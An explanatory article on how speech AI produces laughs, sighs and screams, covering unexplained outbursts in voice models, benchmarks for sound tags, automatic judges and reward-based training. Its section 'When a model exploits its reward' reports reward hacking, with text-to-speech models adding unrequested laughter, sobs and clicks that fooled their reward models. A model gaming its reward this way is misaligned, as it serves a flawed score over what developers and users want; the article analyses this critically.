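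Moshi has screamed without being asked to repeat anything. In Tom's Guide's *I had two voice AIs talk to each other*, a journalist describes trying to get it to talk to another voice AI in 2024. After a few seconds of silence, Moshi let out what he called a "heart-wrenching, stomach-turning scream". He suspected it had reacted to static in his office, but he could never reproduce the sound. He also blamed the model's relatively small size, 7 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training).

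Silence is repetitive too, because five seconds of it fill about 62 nearly identical frames in Moshi's codec. But pauses are common in recorded conversation, so a model should have learned to handle them. If the journalist was right about the static, an unusual input can cause a scream by itself, and Emma's "A"s may have been only one of many ways to cause one.

### Guesses about the laughter

Hindustan Times reports that Antonio Tabet, who shared the Emma clip on X, suggested that excessive repetition can destabilise voice models and lead them to reproduce unusual acoustic patterns. Borodin and colleagues' results support the claim that repetition can destabilise the models, at least for counting. Nobody has tested whether it leads Nuplex to reproduce unusual acoustic patterns.

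Creative Bloq mentions another suggestion, that the model laughed because this was the fastest way to say 100 "A"s. That would require the model to compare ways of completing the task and choose the quickest, but an autoregressive model only has to produce a likely next sound. Emma could also have laughed from the first letter, yet she spoke 30 or more "A"s normally. The suggestion also would not explain the shrieks or the mismatched face.

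A weaker version is more plausible, in which speed contributed to the laugh-like sound without any search for a shortcut. The woman asked for no pauses, so the model may have run the letters together, and short vowels spoken quickly can sound like laughter.

Emma may also have produced a real laugh because a person would have done so. People who attempt a silly task on camera often speed up, stumble, burst out laughing and admit that they have lost count. Emma had joked about the request beforehand and reportedly laughed about it afterwards, so the episode could be a poor imitation of that sequence. Even so, the mismatch between the face and the sound suggests that something went wrong.

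### Tests that would separate the explanations

Nuance Labs could rule out several explanations if it had saved the audio tokens, the sampling settings and any text the model generated alongside its speech. If the text switched from "A" to "ha ha", that would suggest the model had produced a laugh as part of the conversation. If the text still contained only "A"s, the fault arose in the audio generation. The model's token scores would show whether "A" had the highest score until a repetition penalty lowered it.

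Engineers could test the feedback explanation more directly by stopping the model after the thirty-fifth "A", replacing its recent audio with clean copies of the first one, and letting it continue. If the voice became steady again, the accumulated distortion probably caused the breakdown. If the voice still broke down, they would have to look at how the model keeps count or follows the text. They could also insert the distorted "A"s into a new conversation and ask for an ordinary sentence.

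Outsiders can't replace the model's audio history, but Nuance Labs offers developers access to a test version of Nuplex, so they could vary the request:

- Asking for 100 different short words would show whether Emma has trouble with repetition or with any long list.
- Asking for one "A" per second would test the role of speed. If Emma still shrieked, neither the shortcut theory nor its weaker version would explain the result.
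- Asking for "M" or "S" instead of "A" would test the idea of the nearest familiar pattern, which predicts more humming or hissing and less laughter.

They would need many calls for each request, because where the voice fails is also informative. If the risk were the same at every letter and the first failure came, on average, at the thirty-fifth, only about 10% of calls would first fail between the thirty-first and fortieth letters. If most calls first failed in that range, the risk must have risen as the "A"s accumulated, through drift, a growing penalty or a problem with counting.

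An ordinary transcript is an unreliable way to count the letters. When Borodin and colleagues gave the widely used recogniser Whisper recordings with a known number of repetitions, it returned nothing in 60 of 108 trials. In the other 48, its median count was a quarter of the true number. Like the speech model, Whisper generates its output step by step and tends to fail on repetition. A recogniser that analyses each short stretch of sound separately had a median count that was exactly right.

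## Asking for a laugh: how well text-to-speech models obey sound tags and style instructions

The sounds in the earlier cases were hard to judge partly because nobody had written down which sounds the system should make. A sound tag, such as [laugh], marks where in the text a particular nonverbal vocalisation should occur, so anyone can compare the recording with the request. Producing a tagged sound should also be easier than holding a conversation without being told which sounds to make. But when *NV-Bench* (Ni, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested six text-to-speech systems on tagged sentences, the best one made 46 errors for every 100 sounds requested in English.

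A text-to-speech model receives a tag as one more symbol in its text and has learned from tagged recordings which audio tokens tend to go with it. The tag makes a laugh more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so the model can still produce a sigh, a groan or nothing. The command "Alexa, laugh", by contrast, played a stored laugh in 2018.

### How a model learns what [laugh] means

Borisov and colleagues prepared the recordings in their NonverbalTTS collection in four steps:

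1. A detector searched existing speech recordings for ten sounds, including laughs, coughs and sneezes. The researchers set its threshold low so that it would miss few of them, since people would check the results.
2. An alignment program worked out when each word began and ended, which allowed the researchers to put each tag between the right words.
3. Annotators corrected the words and tags. They threw out clips in which people talked over each other or someone in the background laughed.
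4. A program combined three annotators' versions and kept a word or tag only if at least two of them had written it.

In the researchers' example, two annotators write "It's a cat [laugh]" and the third hears a sigh, so the program keeps [laugh]. If all three had chosen different tags, the program would have dropped them all and left the sound untagged, the same problem as in the Emilia collection.

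Borisov and colleagues also trained a model on the same recordings with the tags removed. They scored how closely the sounds in each model's speech matched those in real recordings, with higher scores for closer matches. The model trained without tags scored 0.76, and the one trained with them scored 0.80. The overall difference was small, probably because most of the test clips contained breaths, which a model can learn without tags. For laughs alone, the score rose from 0.20 without tags to 0.25 with them.

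Rare sounds are a harder problem. The collection has thousands of breaths but only 16 sneezes and seven grunts. All seven grunts went into the training set, so none were left to test whether the model had learned to grunt.

Different collections and systems also label sounds differently. *NVV-SuperBench* (Xue, Bian and colleagues, 2026) lists the tags that eight systems accept. ChatTTS has a single tag for laughing, while ElevenLabs, a commercial system, distinguishes "laughs", "laughs harder", "starts laughing" and "giggles". Some systems have one tag for breath, and others separate inhaling from exhaling. A developer who combines several collections therefore has to decide which labels mean the same thing. Suppose that, of 1,000 clips tagged [breath], 700 contained ordinary breaths and 300 contained gasps. A model that reproduced these proportions would gasp at three out of ten [breath]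 tags, which a user who wanted a quiet breath would call an error.

### Four ways to get a tag wrong

A text-to-speech system given the sentence "I told him the truth [laugh] and he believed me" can leave the laugh out, replace it with a sigh, put it in the wrong place, or add a sound that the text doesn't contain.

Ni and colleagues have a speech recogniser write down both the words and the sounds it hears. Their main measure of control, the paralinguistic character error rate (PCER), ignores the words and compares the list of sounds with the list of tags:

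PCER = (wrong sounds + missing sounds + added sounds) / requested sounds

Added sounds can push the PCER above 100%. Xue and colleagues use a different method, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts audio, receives the recording, the text and the name of the requested sound. It decides whether the sound is there and marks its position. A sound of the right kind within a fixed distance of the tag counts as a hit. From the hits, misses and false alarms, the researchers calculate precision, recall and a combined score:

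F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The example sentence would score as follows:

| What the system produces | Error | PCER | Count for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laugh | Missing | 100% | 1 miss |
| A sigh after "truth" | Wrong kind | 100% | 1 miss, and 1 false alarm if Gemini reports the sigh |
| A laugh after "me" | Misplaced | 0% | 1 miss and 1 false alarm, if four words is too far |
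| A laugh after "truth" and a gasp after "me" | Unrequested | 100% | 1 hit, and 1 false alarm if Gemini reports the gasp |
| A laugh after "truth" and another after "me" | Unrequested | 100% | 1 hit |

PCER doesn't detect the misplaced laugh because it leaves out the words around a sound. Ni and colleagues' second measure includes the words, so it counts the misplaced laugh as one missing sound and one added sound. But the sentence has 31 letters and one tag, so those two errors come to only about 6%. The F1 score handles position better but doesn't count the second laugh, because Gemini marks the requested sound only once and otherwise reports only sounds of other kinds.

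Both benchmarks therefore count at least some unrequested sounds, and human listeners in both were asked to mark them down. However, every test sentence contains a request for a sound, so neither benchmark measures how often a system laughs or gasps while reading plain text, as happened in the Alexa counting case.

### Results for tagged text

NV-Bench contains 1,651 recordings of people speaking Mandarin or English, which the researchers took from recent online media and ten annotators checked. It covers 14 kinds of sound, including coughs, laughs, sighs and several short questioning noises such as "huh". Each system had to speak the text of a recording, tags included. These are the PCERs, where lower is better:

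| System | Mandarin, one tag | English, one tag | Mandarin, several tags | English, several tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 9.4% | 8.3% | 23.7% | 21.4% |
| NV-CV3 | 27.7% | 46.1% | 30.0% | 47.1% |
| NV-FlexiVoice | 31.1% | 50.4% | 39.4% | 51.3% |
| Emilia-NV-CV2 | 40.0% | 55.3% | 48.7% | 60.3% |
| CosyVoice3 | 57.7% | 62.8% | 61.9% | 57.8% |
| SMIIP-NV-CV2 | 75.6% | 56.8% | 77.2% | 54.5% |
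| Orpheus TTS | 88.8% | 71.9% | 84.9% | 71.5% |

The human recordings contain the tagged sounds by definition, so the errors counted against them mostly reflect disagreement between the recogniser and the annotators. Some of each system's errors must also come from this disagreement. The researchers trained NV-CV3 themselves, largely on the collections they had used to train the recogniser. This may have improved its score, because both models learned what counts as a sigh from many of the same recordings.

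The Mandarin results were probably better because there was more tagged Mandarin speech to train on. One Mandarin collection used for NV-CV3 contains about 573 hours of it, compared with 17 hours in the English NonverbalTTS dataset.

A system can produce good audio and still follow tags poorly. Orpheus TTS had the worst PCER but scored highest on an automatic measure of sound quality, above even the human recordings. A developer who chose a system by this score alone would have picked the one that was worst at following tags.

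NVV-SuperBench covers 45 kinds of sound, from yawns and hiccups to sobs and whispers, with 50 sentences for each kind in English and 50 in Chinese. Gemini wrote most of the material and people checked it. The researchers tested eight systems that accept tags, but only on the sounds each one supports. Listeners also rated accuracy from 0 to 5, with 0 for a sound that was absent or barely audible. Here are six of the eight systems:

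| System | Sounds supported | F1, English | Listeners, English | F1, Chinese | Listeners, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 12 | 0.72 | 4.21 | 0.68 | 3.41 |
| ChatTTS | 1 | 0.66 | 3.40 | 0.70 | 2.23 |
| Bark | 5 | 0.65 | 2.65 | 0.59 | 1.12 |
| Dia | 13 | 0.63 | 2.99 | – | – |
| CosyVoice 2 | 8 | 0.46 | 2.22 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Fish-Speech | 7 | 0.43 | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

ChatTTS does well partly because it attempts only laughs, which are among the easier sounds. ElevenLabs supports 12 kinds of sound and still got the best listener ratings. Its precision in English was 0.66, so about a third of the sounds Gemini reported were misplaced or not the ones requested.

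Gemini and human listeners disagreed sharply about Fish-Speech's results in Chinese. Gemini detected the requested sound near its tag in about 60% of cases, while listeners gave an average score of 0.13 out of 5, which means they hardly heard it at all. The listeners rated fewer recordings, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The researchers named the requested sound in Gemini's prompt because it had often reported sounds that weren't there when asked an open question. Naming the sound may have made Gemini too likely to report it.

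Across all the systems, laughs, coughs, sneezes, sighs and gasps were relatively easy to produce. Quiet mouth sounds such as "tsk" and lip smacks were hard, and so was crying, which a system has to sustain over a longer stretch of speech. Neither benchmark has a category for screams, the sound that caused the most alarm in the Grok, Emma and Moshi cases.

### Instructions in plain language

Instead of using tags, a user can describe the voice they want. *INSTRUCTTTSEVAL* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, June 2025) tested how well models follow such descriptions, using 6,000 English and Chinese instructions based on expressive clips from films and television. The instructions came in three forms: a list of properties such as pitch, speed and volume; a free description of the style; and a role or scene, such as someone phoning the emergency services after an accident. Gemini judged whether each recording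 fitted its instruction.

In English, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash speech model satisfied 88.7% of the instructions on average, and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts satisfied 68.5%. The best openly available system reached 50.4%. The original human recordings scored 84.3%, less than Gemini Flash. However, the judge was also a Gemini model, and Huang and colleagues warn that language models tend to favour their own output, so Gemini Flash's score may be too high.

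These scores don't separate the four kinds of error. A recording passes if its main features fit the instruction, so an added gasp might go unnoticed. The researchers also examined eight instructions in detail. Only gpt-4o-mini-tts and the two Gemini models laughed when told to, and no system sighed. When an instruction called for "piercing screams", three systems sounded as if they were in pain but none screamed. Only gpt-4o-mini-tts showed signs of real shouting.

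Four months earlier, Grok 3 had screamed for half a minute after repeated requests to be louder. Grok 3 was a different kind of system, and repeated requests may have more effect than a single written instruction. Eight examples are also too few to show that text-to-speech models could not scream in 2025.

NVV-SuperBench also tested seven systems that take descriptions. Listeners rated how well each one followed the request for a sound, again from 0 to 5. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.74, gpt-4o-mini-tts 1.89 and the Parler-TTS models less than 1. ElevenLabs scored 4.21 with tagged text, but this is not directly comparable because it had to produce only the 12 sounds it supports, while the systems that take descriptions had to attempt all 45.

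Descriptions also led to unrequested speech. According to a speech recogniser, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a word error rate of 58.8% in English, compared with 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers listened and found that Gemini models sometimes read out part of the instructions, repeated the text, added their own sentences or drew out a laugh until the recogniser transcribed it as a string of "ha ha ha". Listeners still rated Flash 4 out of 5 for naturalness. The additions sounded human, so a test of naturalness alone would not have revealed them.

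The researchers also compared the same sentences with and without a request for a sound. Listeners found ElevenLabs' English speech more expressive and more natural when it used tags. Gemini 2.5 Pro's speech was barely more expressive with descriptions, and slightly less natural. The researchers tried each method with a different model, so the tags may not explain the difference.

### Setting how long a sound lasts

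An ordinary [cry] tag doesn't specify the length or form of the crying. *Toward Natural Emotional Text-to-Speech System with Fine-Grained Non-Verbal Expression Control* (Zhou, Atmaja and Sakti, 2026) uses tags that spell out the sounds. In the tag "(crying) wuuuuu whep", each "whep" is one sob, and the number of u's sets the length of the wail. "Wuu" lasts about a second and each further "u" adds about 0.2 seconds, so "wuuuuu" specifies a wail of about 1.6 seconds. For laughter, the number of "ha"s sets the number of bursts.

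They took recordings of 60 women laughing, cheering, yelling, crying and screaming, cut them at the silences into 739 clips and transcribed them in this way. They then trained a model on these clips and nine hours of emotional speech. Fifteen listeners heard sentences with ambiguous wording, such as "what did you do", and had to say whether the speaker was happy, sad, afraid or angry.

With the spelled-out sounds, listeners identified the emotion correctly 78.8% of the time, 13.3 points more often than with words alone. Screams helped most with fear, which listeners recognised 82.7% of the time. Anger remained the hardest to recognise, at 64.3%, perhaps because people also yell for other reasons. Speech without the added sounds seemed slightly more natural.

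For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on NonverbalTTS, which has one tag for all laughs. Many listeners thought this version's happy sentences were sad because the laughs were quiet and subdued. This illustrates that a plain [laugh] tag doesn't specify the kind of laugh, though the two datasets also differ in recording quality and laugh intensity.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether the sounds had the requested length. The listening test shows that the sounds conveyed emotions, but a system could pass it while producing a three-second wail for every "wuu". Comparing the length of the generated wails with the number of u's would show whether the system followed the requested length. A developer could also use a requested length as a limit and cut off any sound that ran well past it.

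### Learning to laugh from coughs

If a sound is rare in the training data, recordings of a different sound may help. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta with a version of CosyVoice 2 in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Token Transfer for Data-Efficient Non-Verbal Text-to-Speech*. After they trained it on about 27,000 hours of plain speech, it produced no nonverbal sounds on the test sentences. They then trained it further on 200 tagged laughs, either alone or with about 3,200 examples of another sound, and gave each version the same 400 sentences. They requested a laugh in 100 of them.

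The researchers report precision and recall. If each of those 100 sentences asked for one laugh, the figures correspond to these numbers of laughs:

| Added to the 200 laughs | Laughs where requested (out of 100) | Other laughs | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 51 | 0.170 |
| Coughs | 46 | 28 | 0.529 |
| Breaths | 31 | 12 | 0.434 |
| Lip smacks | 29 | 17 | 0.397 |
| Sighs | 27 | 16 | 0.378 |
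| Plain speech | 2 | 22 | 0.032 |

Training a text-to-speech model to laugh on request also made it laugh without a request. The model had never laughed in the test, but after 200 training examples it laughed 65 times, including 51 times where no laugh was requested. Adding coughs to the training more than tripled the requested laughs and nearly halved the unrequested ones.

Adding more laughs to the training data did not have the same effect. Trained on 1,600 laughs alone, the model produced 51 of the requested laughs and 55 unrequested ones. Adding coughs to the 1,600 laughs raised the requested laughs to 66 and cut the unrequested ones to 24. Of the sounds added to the 200 laughs, coughs gave the highest F1, but a developer mainly worried about unrequested laughter might prefer breaths, which left only 12 unrequested laughs.

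Pan and colleagues suggest that coughs help because the body produces laughs and coughs in related ways, with bursts of air through the vocal folds. Coughs may also help by teaching the model to tell tags apart. If some of the other 300 sentences had tags for coughs or breaths, a model trained on only one tag might have produced a laugh for all of them. Testing the models on sentences without tags would help separate the two explanations.

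The recogniser that counted the laughs was unreliable, with an F1 of only 0.712 on real recordings, so some of the "other" laughs may be recognition errors. The best models scored about 0.70, close to the highest value this test could measure. A second recogniser, which processed the model's tokens before they became audio, showed the same pattern, so the improvement came from the choice of tokens. The researchers tested only laughter as the target sound and did not ask people to listen.

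### Whether automatic judges hear what people hear

Human listening tests are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use models to score speech instead. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (Manku, Tang and colleagues, 2025) automates both the writing of test sentences and the scoring. Such scores are more trustworthy for some questions than for others.

Gemini agrees fairly well with people on broad questions about style. Huang and colleagues gave Gemini and three people 300 pairs of recordings and instructions, half of them deliberately mismatched. Gemini agreed with the majority of the people 79% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Agreement was 87% when the instructions listed acoustic properties but only 71% when they described roles and scenes.

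For counting errors, a recogniser trained on nonverbal sounds also gives useful results. Ni and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between PCER and listeners' ratings of how well the systems followed the tags. (A correlation of −1 would mean that the two always ranked the recordings in exactly opposite order, as they should, because a high PCER is bad.)

Judging the quality of a single sound is harder. In *NVMOS*, Mai, Ji and colleagues (2026) had three experts rate the laughs, sighs and other sounds in 7,784 clips, and compared five language models' ratings with the experts' on a test set of 389 clips. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a correlation of 0.468. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge in NVV-SuperBench, reached 0.381, and two of the others showed practically no correlation. Correlations between pairs of experts ranged from 0.589 to 0.699.

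The models made some basic mistakes, such as missing clear sighs and sniffles, giving high scores to sounds that were not there, and mistaking a sneeze for a laugh. Mai and colleagues suspect that the models judge the sentence as a whole instead of focusing on one short and often quiet sound. Such a model could easily miss a gasp in the middle of a long answer.

They then trained a smaller model that uses the tag to find the relevant part of the recording. Its output had a correlation of 0.697 with the average of three experts' ratings, which they describe as expert level or better. This comparison slightly favors the model, because an average is easier to predict than one person's ratings.

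A judge's weaknesses become more serious when developers use its judgments to train a model. In *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated eight recordings of each training sentence with a version of CosyVoice 2. They used the recogniser from NV-Bench to pick the recordings with the fewest and the most errors, then trained the model to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. PCER for Mandarin sentences with one tag fell from 32.8% to 21.3%, and the model also made fewer mistakes in the words. A second round of the same training raised PCER to 56.9%, so the method can quickly make a model worse.

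The same recogniser had guided the training and measured this improvement, so Li and colleagues asked 11 people to compare a variant trained for both accuracy and sound quality with an ordinary fine-tuned model, using sentences with several tags. On the accuracy of the sounds, they judged the models tied in 68.6% of comparisons, preferred the variant in 17.4% and preferred the fine-tuned model in 14.0%. The variant's PCER was only about four points better, which may be too small a difference for people to notice.

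The listeners and the automatic judge disagreed about naturalness. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the new model 2.97 out of 5 and the old one 2.37. The listeners preferred the new model in 34.5% of comparisons and the old one in 34.9%, and heard no difference in the rest.

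## Teaching a conversational model when to laugh, sigh or stay neutral

In a conversation, nobody writes tags to mark laughs and sighs, so a speech model has to determine whether its reply should contain an emotional sound, and if so, which one and where. If a user says "I failed my driving test again", a sigh may come across as sympathy and a laugh as mockery. Even a user who is laughing may not want a laugh in return. *I Know Your Feelings Before You Do* (2023) describes a demonstration in which a robot answered some of a user's laughs with its own but stayed quiet when the user laughed only to relieve embarrassment.

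In *Speech LLMs That Breathe* (October 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried to teach two conversational speech models when to laugh, sigh or stay neutral. Each model learned to write its own sound tags in the text of its reply, then speak the reply with those sounds included.

### A predictor trained on Mandarin speech

Liu and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to judge whether a sound fits, using 200,000 examples of real Mandarin speech with tags for nonverbal sounds. The project covers 13 kinds of sound, including laughs, sighs and breaths. When an example had only one turn, another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, invented two or three sentences of context. The trained model estimates how likely each sound is at each position in a text.

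The test recordings contained about 7,000 real sounds in 317,000 possible positions, or one in 45. If you pick one position where the speaker made a sound and one where the speaker didn't, the predictor gives the first a higher probability about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It ranked the correct kind of sound among its top ten of 13 choices in 92.2% of cases, compared with 77% for a random ranking, and in its top two more than half the time, compared with 15%.

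Liu and colleagues also used the predictor as a filter. It accepted 88.6% of genuine dialogues and rejected 91.3% of those with sounds inserted at random. Random insertions are fairly easy to reject, since many land mid-phrase. A laugh at the end of a sad sentence would be a harder test. The predictor uses only text, so it makes the same prediction whether a user sounds amused or upset.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro then wrote short exchanges with emotional content and added tags to existing role-play dialogues. The predictor checked the tags, and a commercial text-to-speech system voiced the dialogues. In the first stage of training, the models learned to answer spoken input with tagged text. Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out its own replies and learns from their scores. In the last stage, the models learned to produce the speech.

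### One update with four replies

Their method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model generates several replies to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *EMO-RL* (2025) explains that comparing replies within a group avoids using a separate network to estimate how good a reply ought to be.

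The score, or reward, has five parts:

- **Appropriateness:** a sound gets 1 point if the predictor ranks it above every other kind of sound at that position, but only half a point if it is a breath or something similar that fits almost anywhere. Otherwise it gets 0. The program averages these points over the reply and adds a bonus if every sound scores 1.
- **Count:** the reply gets 1 − |n − m| / max(m, 2), with a minimum of 0. Here n is the number of sounds in the reply and m is the number in a reference reply from the training data.
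- **Consistency:** the program divides the number of kinds of sound that appear in both replies by the number that appear in either.
- **Distribution:** the reply scores higher if its mix of sounds resembles the mix in the whole training set.
- **Format:** a malformed or undefined tag costs 1 point.

In this invented example of one update, the user has failed a driving test, and the reference reply contains one sigh. To keep the sums short, the example weights the first three parts equally and leaves out the other two and the bonus.

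| Reply | Appropriateness | Count | Consistency | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sigh | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.60 |
| A sigh and a laugh | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| One laugh | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.53 |
| No sound | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.07 |

The advantage measures how far a reply is above or below the group's average:

advantage = (total − average total) / standard deviation

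The average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.94. The update therefore makes the tokens of the first reply more likely and those of the last two less likely, and it leaves the second reply alone. GRPO also limits the size of each step. With a limit of 20%, a sigh with a probability of 10% would stop gaining from this update once it reached 12%. The model then generates new replies and the process repeats.

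In this example, laughing at bad news scores higher than making no sound, whatever the weights. Both replies get 0 for appropriateness (assuming a reply without sounds gets no points there) and 0 for consistency. The count term considers only the number of sounds, and the distribution term gives 0 to a reply without sounds. So whenever the reference contains one sound, a reply with one wrong sound scores higher than a reply with none.

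The appropriateness term does little to teach a model to stay neutral because it compares sounds only with one another, not with silence. If the reference had no sounds, a neutral reply would get 1 point for count and a reply with one sigh would get 0.5. But the reply with the sigh could get another point if the predictor ranked a sigh above the other sounds. With equal weights, it would then score 1.5 and the neutral reply 1, unless the consistency term also gives a point when neither the reply nor the reference has sounds. Liu and colleagues do not specify that case or publish the weights.

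### What the training improved

The main result is the share of replies in which every sound was appropriate:

| Model and type of conversation | After the first stage | After GRPO | After speech training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VocalNet, empathy | 85.2% | 93.5% | 96.0% |
| VITA-Qinyu, empathy | 89.6% | 91.0% | 84.6% |
| VocalNet, role-play | 96.8% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| VITA-Qinyu, role-play | 94.5% | 96.0% | 95.0% |

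GRPO clearly helped VocalNet in the conversations that called for empathy, where the share of replies with an inappropriate sound fell from 14.8% to 6.5%. The other gains were small. However, the test used the same criteria that had been used to filter the training dialogues, and the predictor behind that filter also supplied part of the reward. Agreement with the reference replies did not rise consistently. At the level of whole replies, it rose from 30.0% to 33.0% for VITA-Qinyu in role-play but fell from 22.4% to 21.3% for VocalNet in the empathy conversations, where GRPO had helped most. A prompt can have several natural answers, as Liu and colleagues point out, but VocalNet's scores would show the same pattern if it had learned the predictor's quirks. A listening test on when the sounds occurred would help show which explanation is right.

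The results show that the models made better choices of sounds by the predictor's standard, but not that they made fewer unrequested sounds. Liu and colleagues did not report how often the models made a sound where a neutral reply would have been better, nor did they test whether the count and distribution terms prevented overuse. The reward also applied to the written tags, before any audio existed, so it could not penalise a laugh that the speech generator added on its own.

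VocalNet predicts a single stream of tokens that mainly represent what the voice is saying, and a later component adds the acoustic detail. VITA-Qinyu predicts tokens from several codebooks, which include the acoustic detail, much as Moshi does. Five listeners rated VITA-Qinyu's nonverbal sounds slightly higher than VocalNet's, at 3.84 out of 5 compared with 3.78 in empathy conversations and 4.08 compared with 3.94 in role-play. The gap was larger on an automatic measure of overall speech quality, where VITA-Qinyu scored 3.54 and 3.64 and VocalNet scored 2.85 and 3.04.

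Liu and colleagues conclude that several codebooks work better for expressive speech. That is plausible, since a single stream can encode little of the texture of a sigh, but the models differ in other ways. VITA-Qinyu also became somewhat worse at choosing sounds during its speech training, which changed parts of its language model. VocalNet's speech training changed only the speech generator.

### When a model exploits its reward

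A reward only approximates what the developer wants, so a model may learn to raise its score in ways the developer does not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose the reward comes from an emotion classifier that gives a cheerful sentence 0.6 and the same sentence with a laugh 0.9 (invented numbers). In any group of replies, those with a laugh will tend to score above average, whether or not the laugh suits the conversation. After enough updates, the model may laugh in nearly every cheerful reply, because the score does not fall when the laughter becomes repetitive.

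In *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, Gao, Du and Zhang (2025) gave the text-to-speech model CosyVoice 2 instructions such as "Your emotion is happy" and rewarded it when a second model recognised the requested emotion in its speech tokens. CosyVoice 2 learned to add laughter, sobs and breaths that were in neither the text nor the instruction. One of their examples is a plain sentence about a new neighbourhood library. The model was also rewarded for getting the words right, but this did not prevent the additions, perhaps because a laugh between words need not make the words harder to recognise.

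Gao and colleagues present the sounds as an intriguing way to convey emotion, and they might be welcome in a story. A classifier labelled 92% of the happy English samples as happy, up from 80%, but it had also supplied the emotion labels for training the reward model. Gao and colleagues did not count the added sounds, so it is unknown how often the system laughed.

Listeners did notice a cost in a follow-up experiment. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, found that a model trained with this method produced mouth clicks and harsh consonants that fooled the reward model. Twenty Mandarin speakers rated 50 sentences from each system:

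| Version of CosyVoice 2 | Emotion (out of 5) | Naturalness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Further trained on emotional speech | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Trained with the original reward model | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| Trained with the improved reward model | 3.78 | 3.81 |

The original reward model improved the emotion but lowered the naturalness score from 3.72 to 3.61. That drop is within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence by itself. Wang and colleagues then trained the reward model to be less confident, cope with mixed recordings and resist small distortions. The naturalness score was higher with the new version, which suggests that it reduced the unwanted clicks, but the researchers did not count the clicks either.

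Both experiments passed corrections from the reward model straight back to the speech model, a method that Wang and colleagues say can quickly amplify a flaw. GRPO can amplify flaws too. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) used it to make speech that suits older adults. In one comparison, the reward model gave two generated recordings 3.50 and 3.67, and the real human recording 2.67. The generated speech was longer and had more silences, and older listeners rated it among the lowest of the systems tested.

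Rewarding a model for emotional speech can also make it get more words wrong. In *HPRO*, Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed the parts of their reward that protected the content, and word errors rose from 4.02% to 13.61%. The speech also matched the target emotion less closely, with similarity falling from 0.672 to 0.584.

Developers can attach conditions to a reward. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if the speech contains too many wrong characters, to prevent "expressive gibberish". The system in *GLM-TTS Technical Report* (2025), which also uses GRPO, gets a reward for laughter only if the text contains at least two laughter words in a row (such as "ha ha"), a detector finds a laugh, and a speech recogniser does not transcribe that laugh as words. The last condition encourages the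 model to laugh instead of reading out the syllables.

With the largest weight on this reward, the system's emotion score rose from 0.44 to 0.72, while its similarity to the target voice fell slightly, from 76.3 to 74.8. The report attributes the fall to the different timbre of a laugh. It gives no count of laughs in texts without laughter words. The laughter reward neither encourages nor penalises laughter in those texts, but the separate reward for emotion might still encourage it.

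Overuse of laughter would be fairly easy to measure. *Towards human-like spoken dialogue generation between AI agents from written dialogue* (2023) ran a laughter detector over generated conversations and found 1,275 laughs, compared with 1,268 in the human recordings. For everyday talk, *We went to look for meaning and all we got were these* (2021) reports about one laugh per 14 utterances in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. A model that laughed in every third reply would be well above that rate. Matching the human total is not enough, because a model could do so while laughing at the wrong moments, such as in response to bad news.

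### Replies that suit the user's tone

A user can say "I just bumped into my ex" with surprise or with sadness, and the same answer won't suit both. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built the *ParaS2S* test from such sentences, each worded neutrally and spoken in two contrasting ways. For example, a happy speaker who mentions plans for a new shopping mall should get a cheerful answer, while an angry one should get sympathy. The pairs also cover sarcasm, age and gender. Most of the recordings are synthetic, and three people checked them. The rest are real speech from two collections of emotional dialogue.

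An automatic judge scores each reply from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues found that language models that take audio as input often inferred a speaker's tone from the words. They therefore used separate models to transcribe the speech and describe how it sounds, and a text model to score the reply based on their output. They trained some of these models on identical sentences spoken in different tones, so that the models could not infer the tone from the words alone. The judge's correlation with human scores was 0.776 when it was given the correct label for the user's tone and 0.723 when it had to infer the tone, compared with 0.618 for a single audio model.

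They then trained Kimi-Audio, an open speech-to-speech model, first on example replies and then with GRPO. A faster model that imitated the judge scored eight replies per prompt.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, original | 2.35 |
| Cascaded system that ignores the user's tone | 3.18 |
| GPT-4o's audio model | 3.40 |
| Gemini | 3.55 |
| Kimi-Audio after training on examples | 3.96 |
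| Kimi-Audio after GRPO | 4.38 |
| Cascaded system that receives the correct tone | 4.73 |

A model that doesn't respond to tone at all can still score near 3, because giving the same answer to both deliveries often earns 5 for one and 1 for the other. GRPO raised Kimi-Audio's score by about 11% over training on examples alone, and the score also improved on real speech (from 3.71 to 4.16). Training on 20 hours of examples followed by GRPO beat training on 100 hours of examples without it. With only five hours of examples, GRPO gave no improvement because the model produced too few good replies to learn from.

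Some of the test's assumptions are debatable. In one example, the ideal answer to "Help me pick workout clothes for the gym" depends on whether the user sounds male or female, and not every user would want a model to guess their gender.

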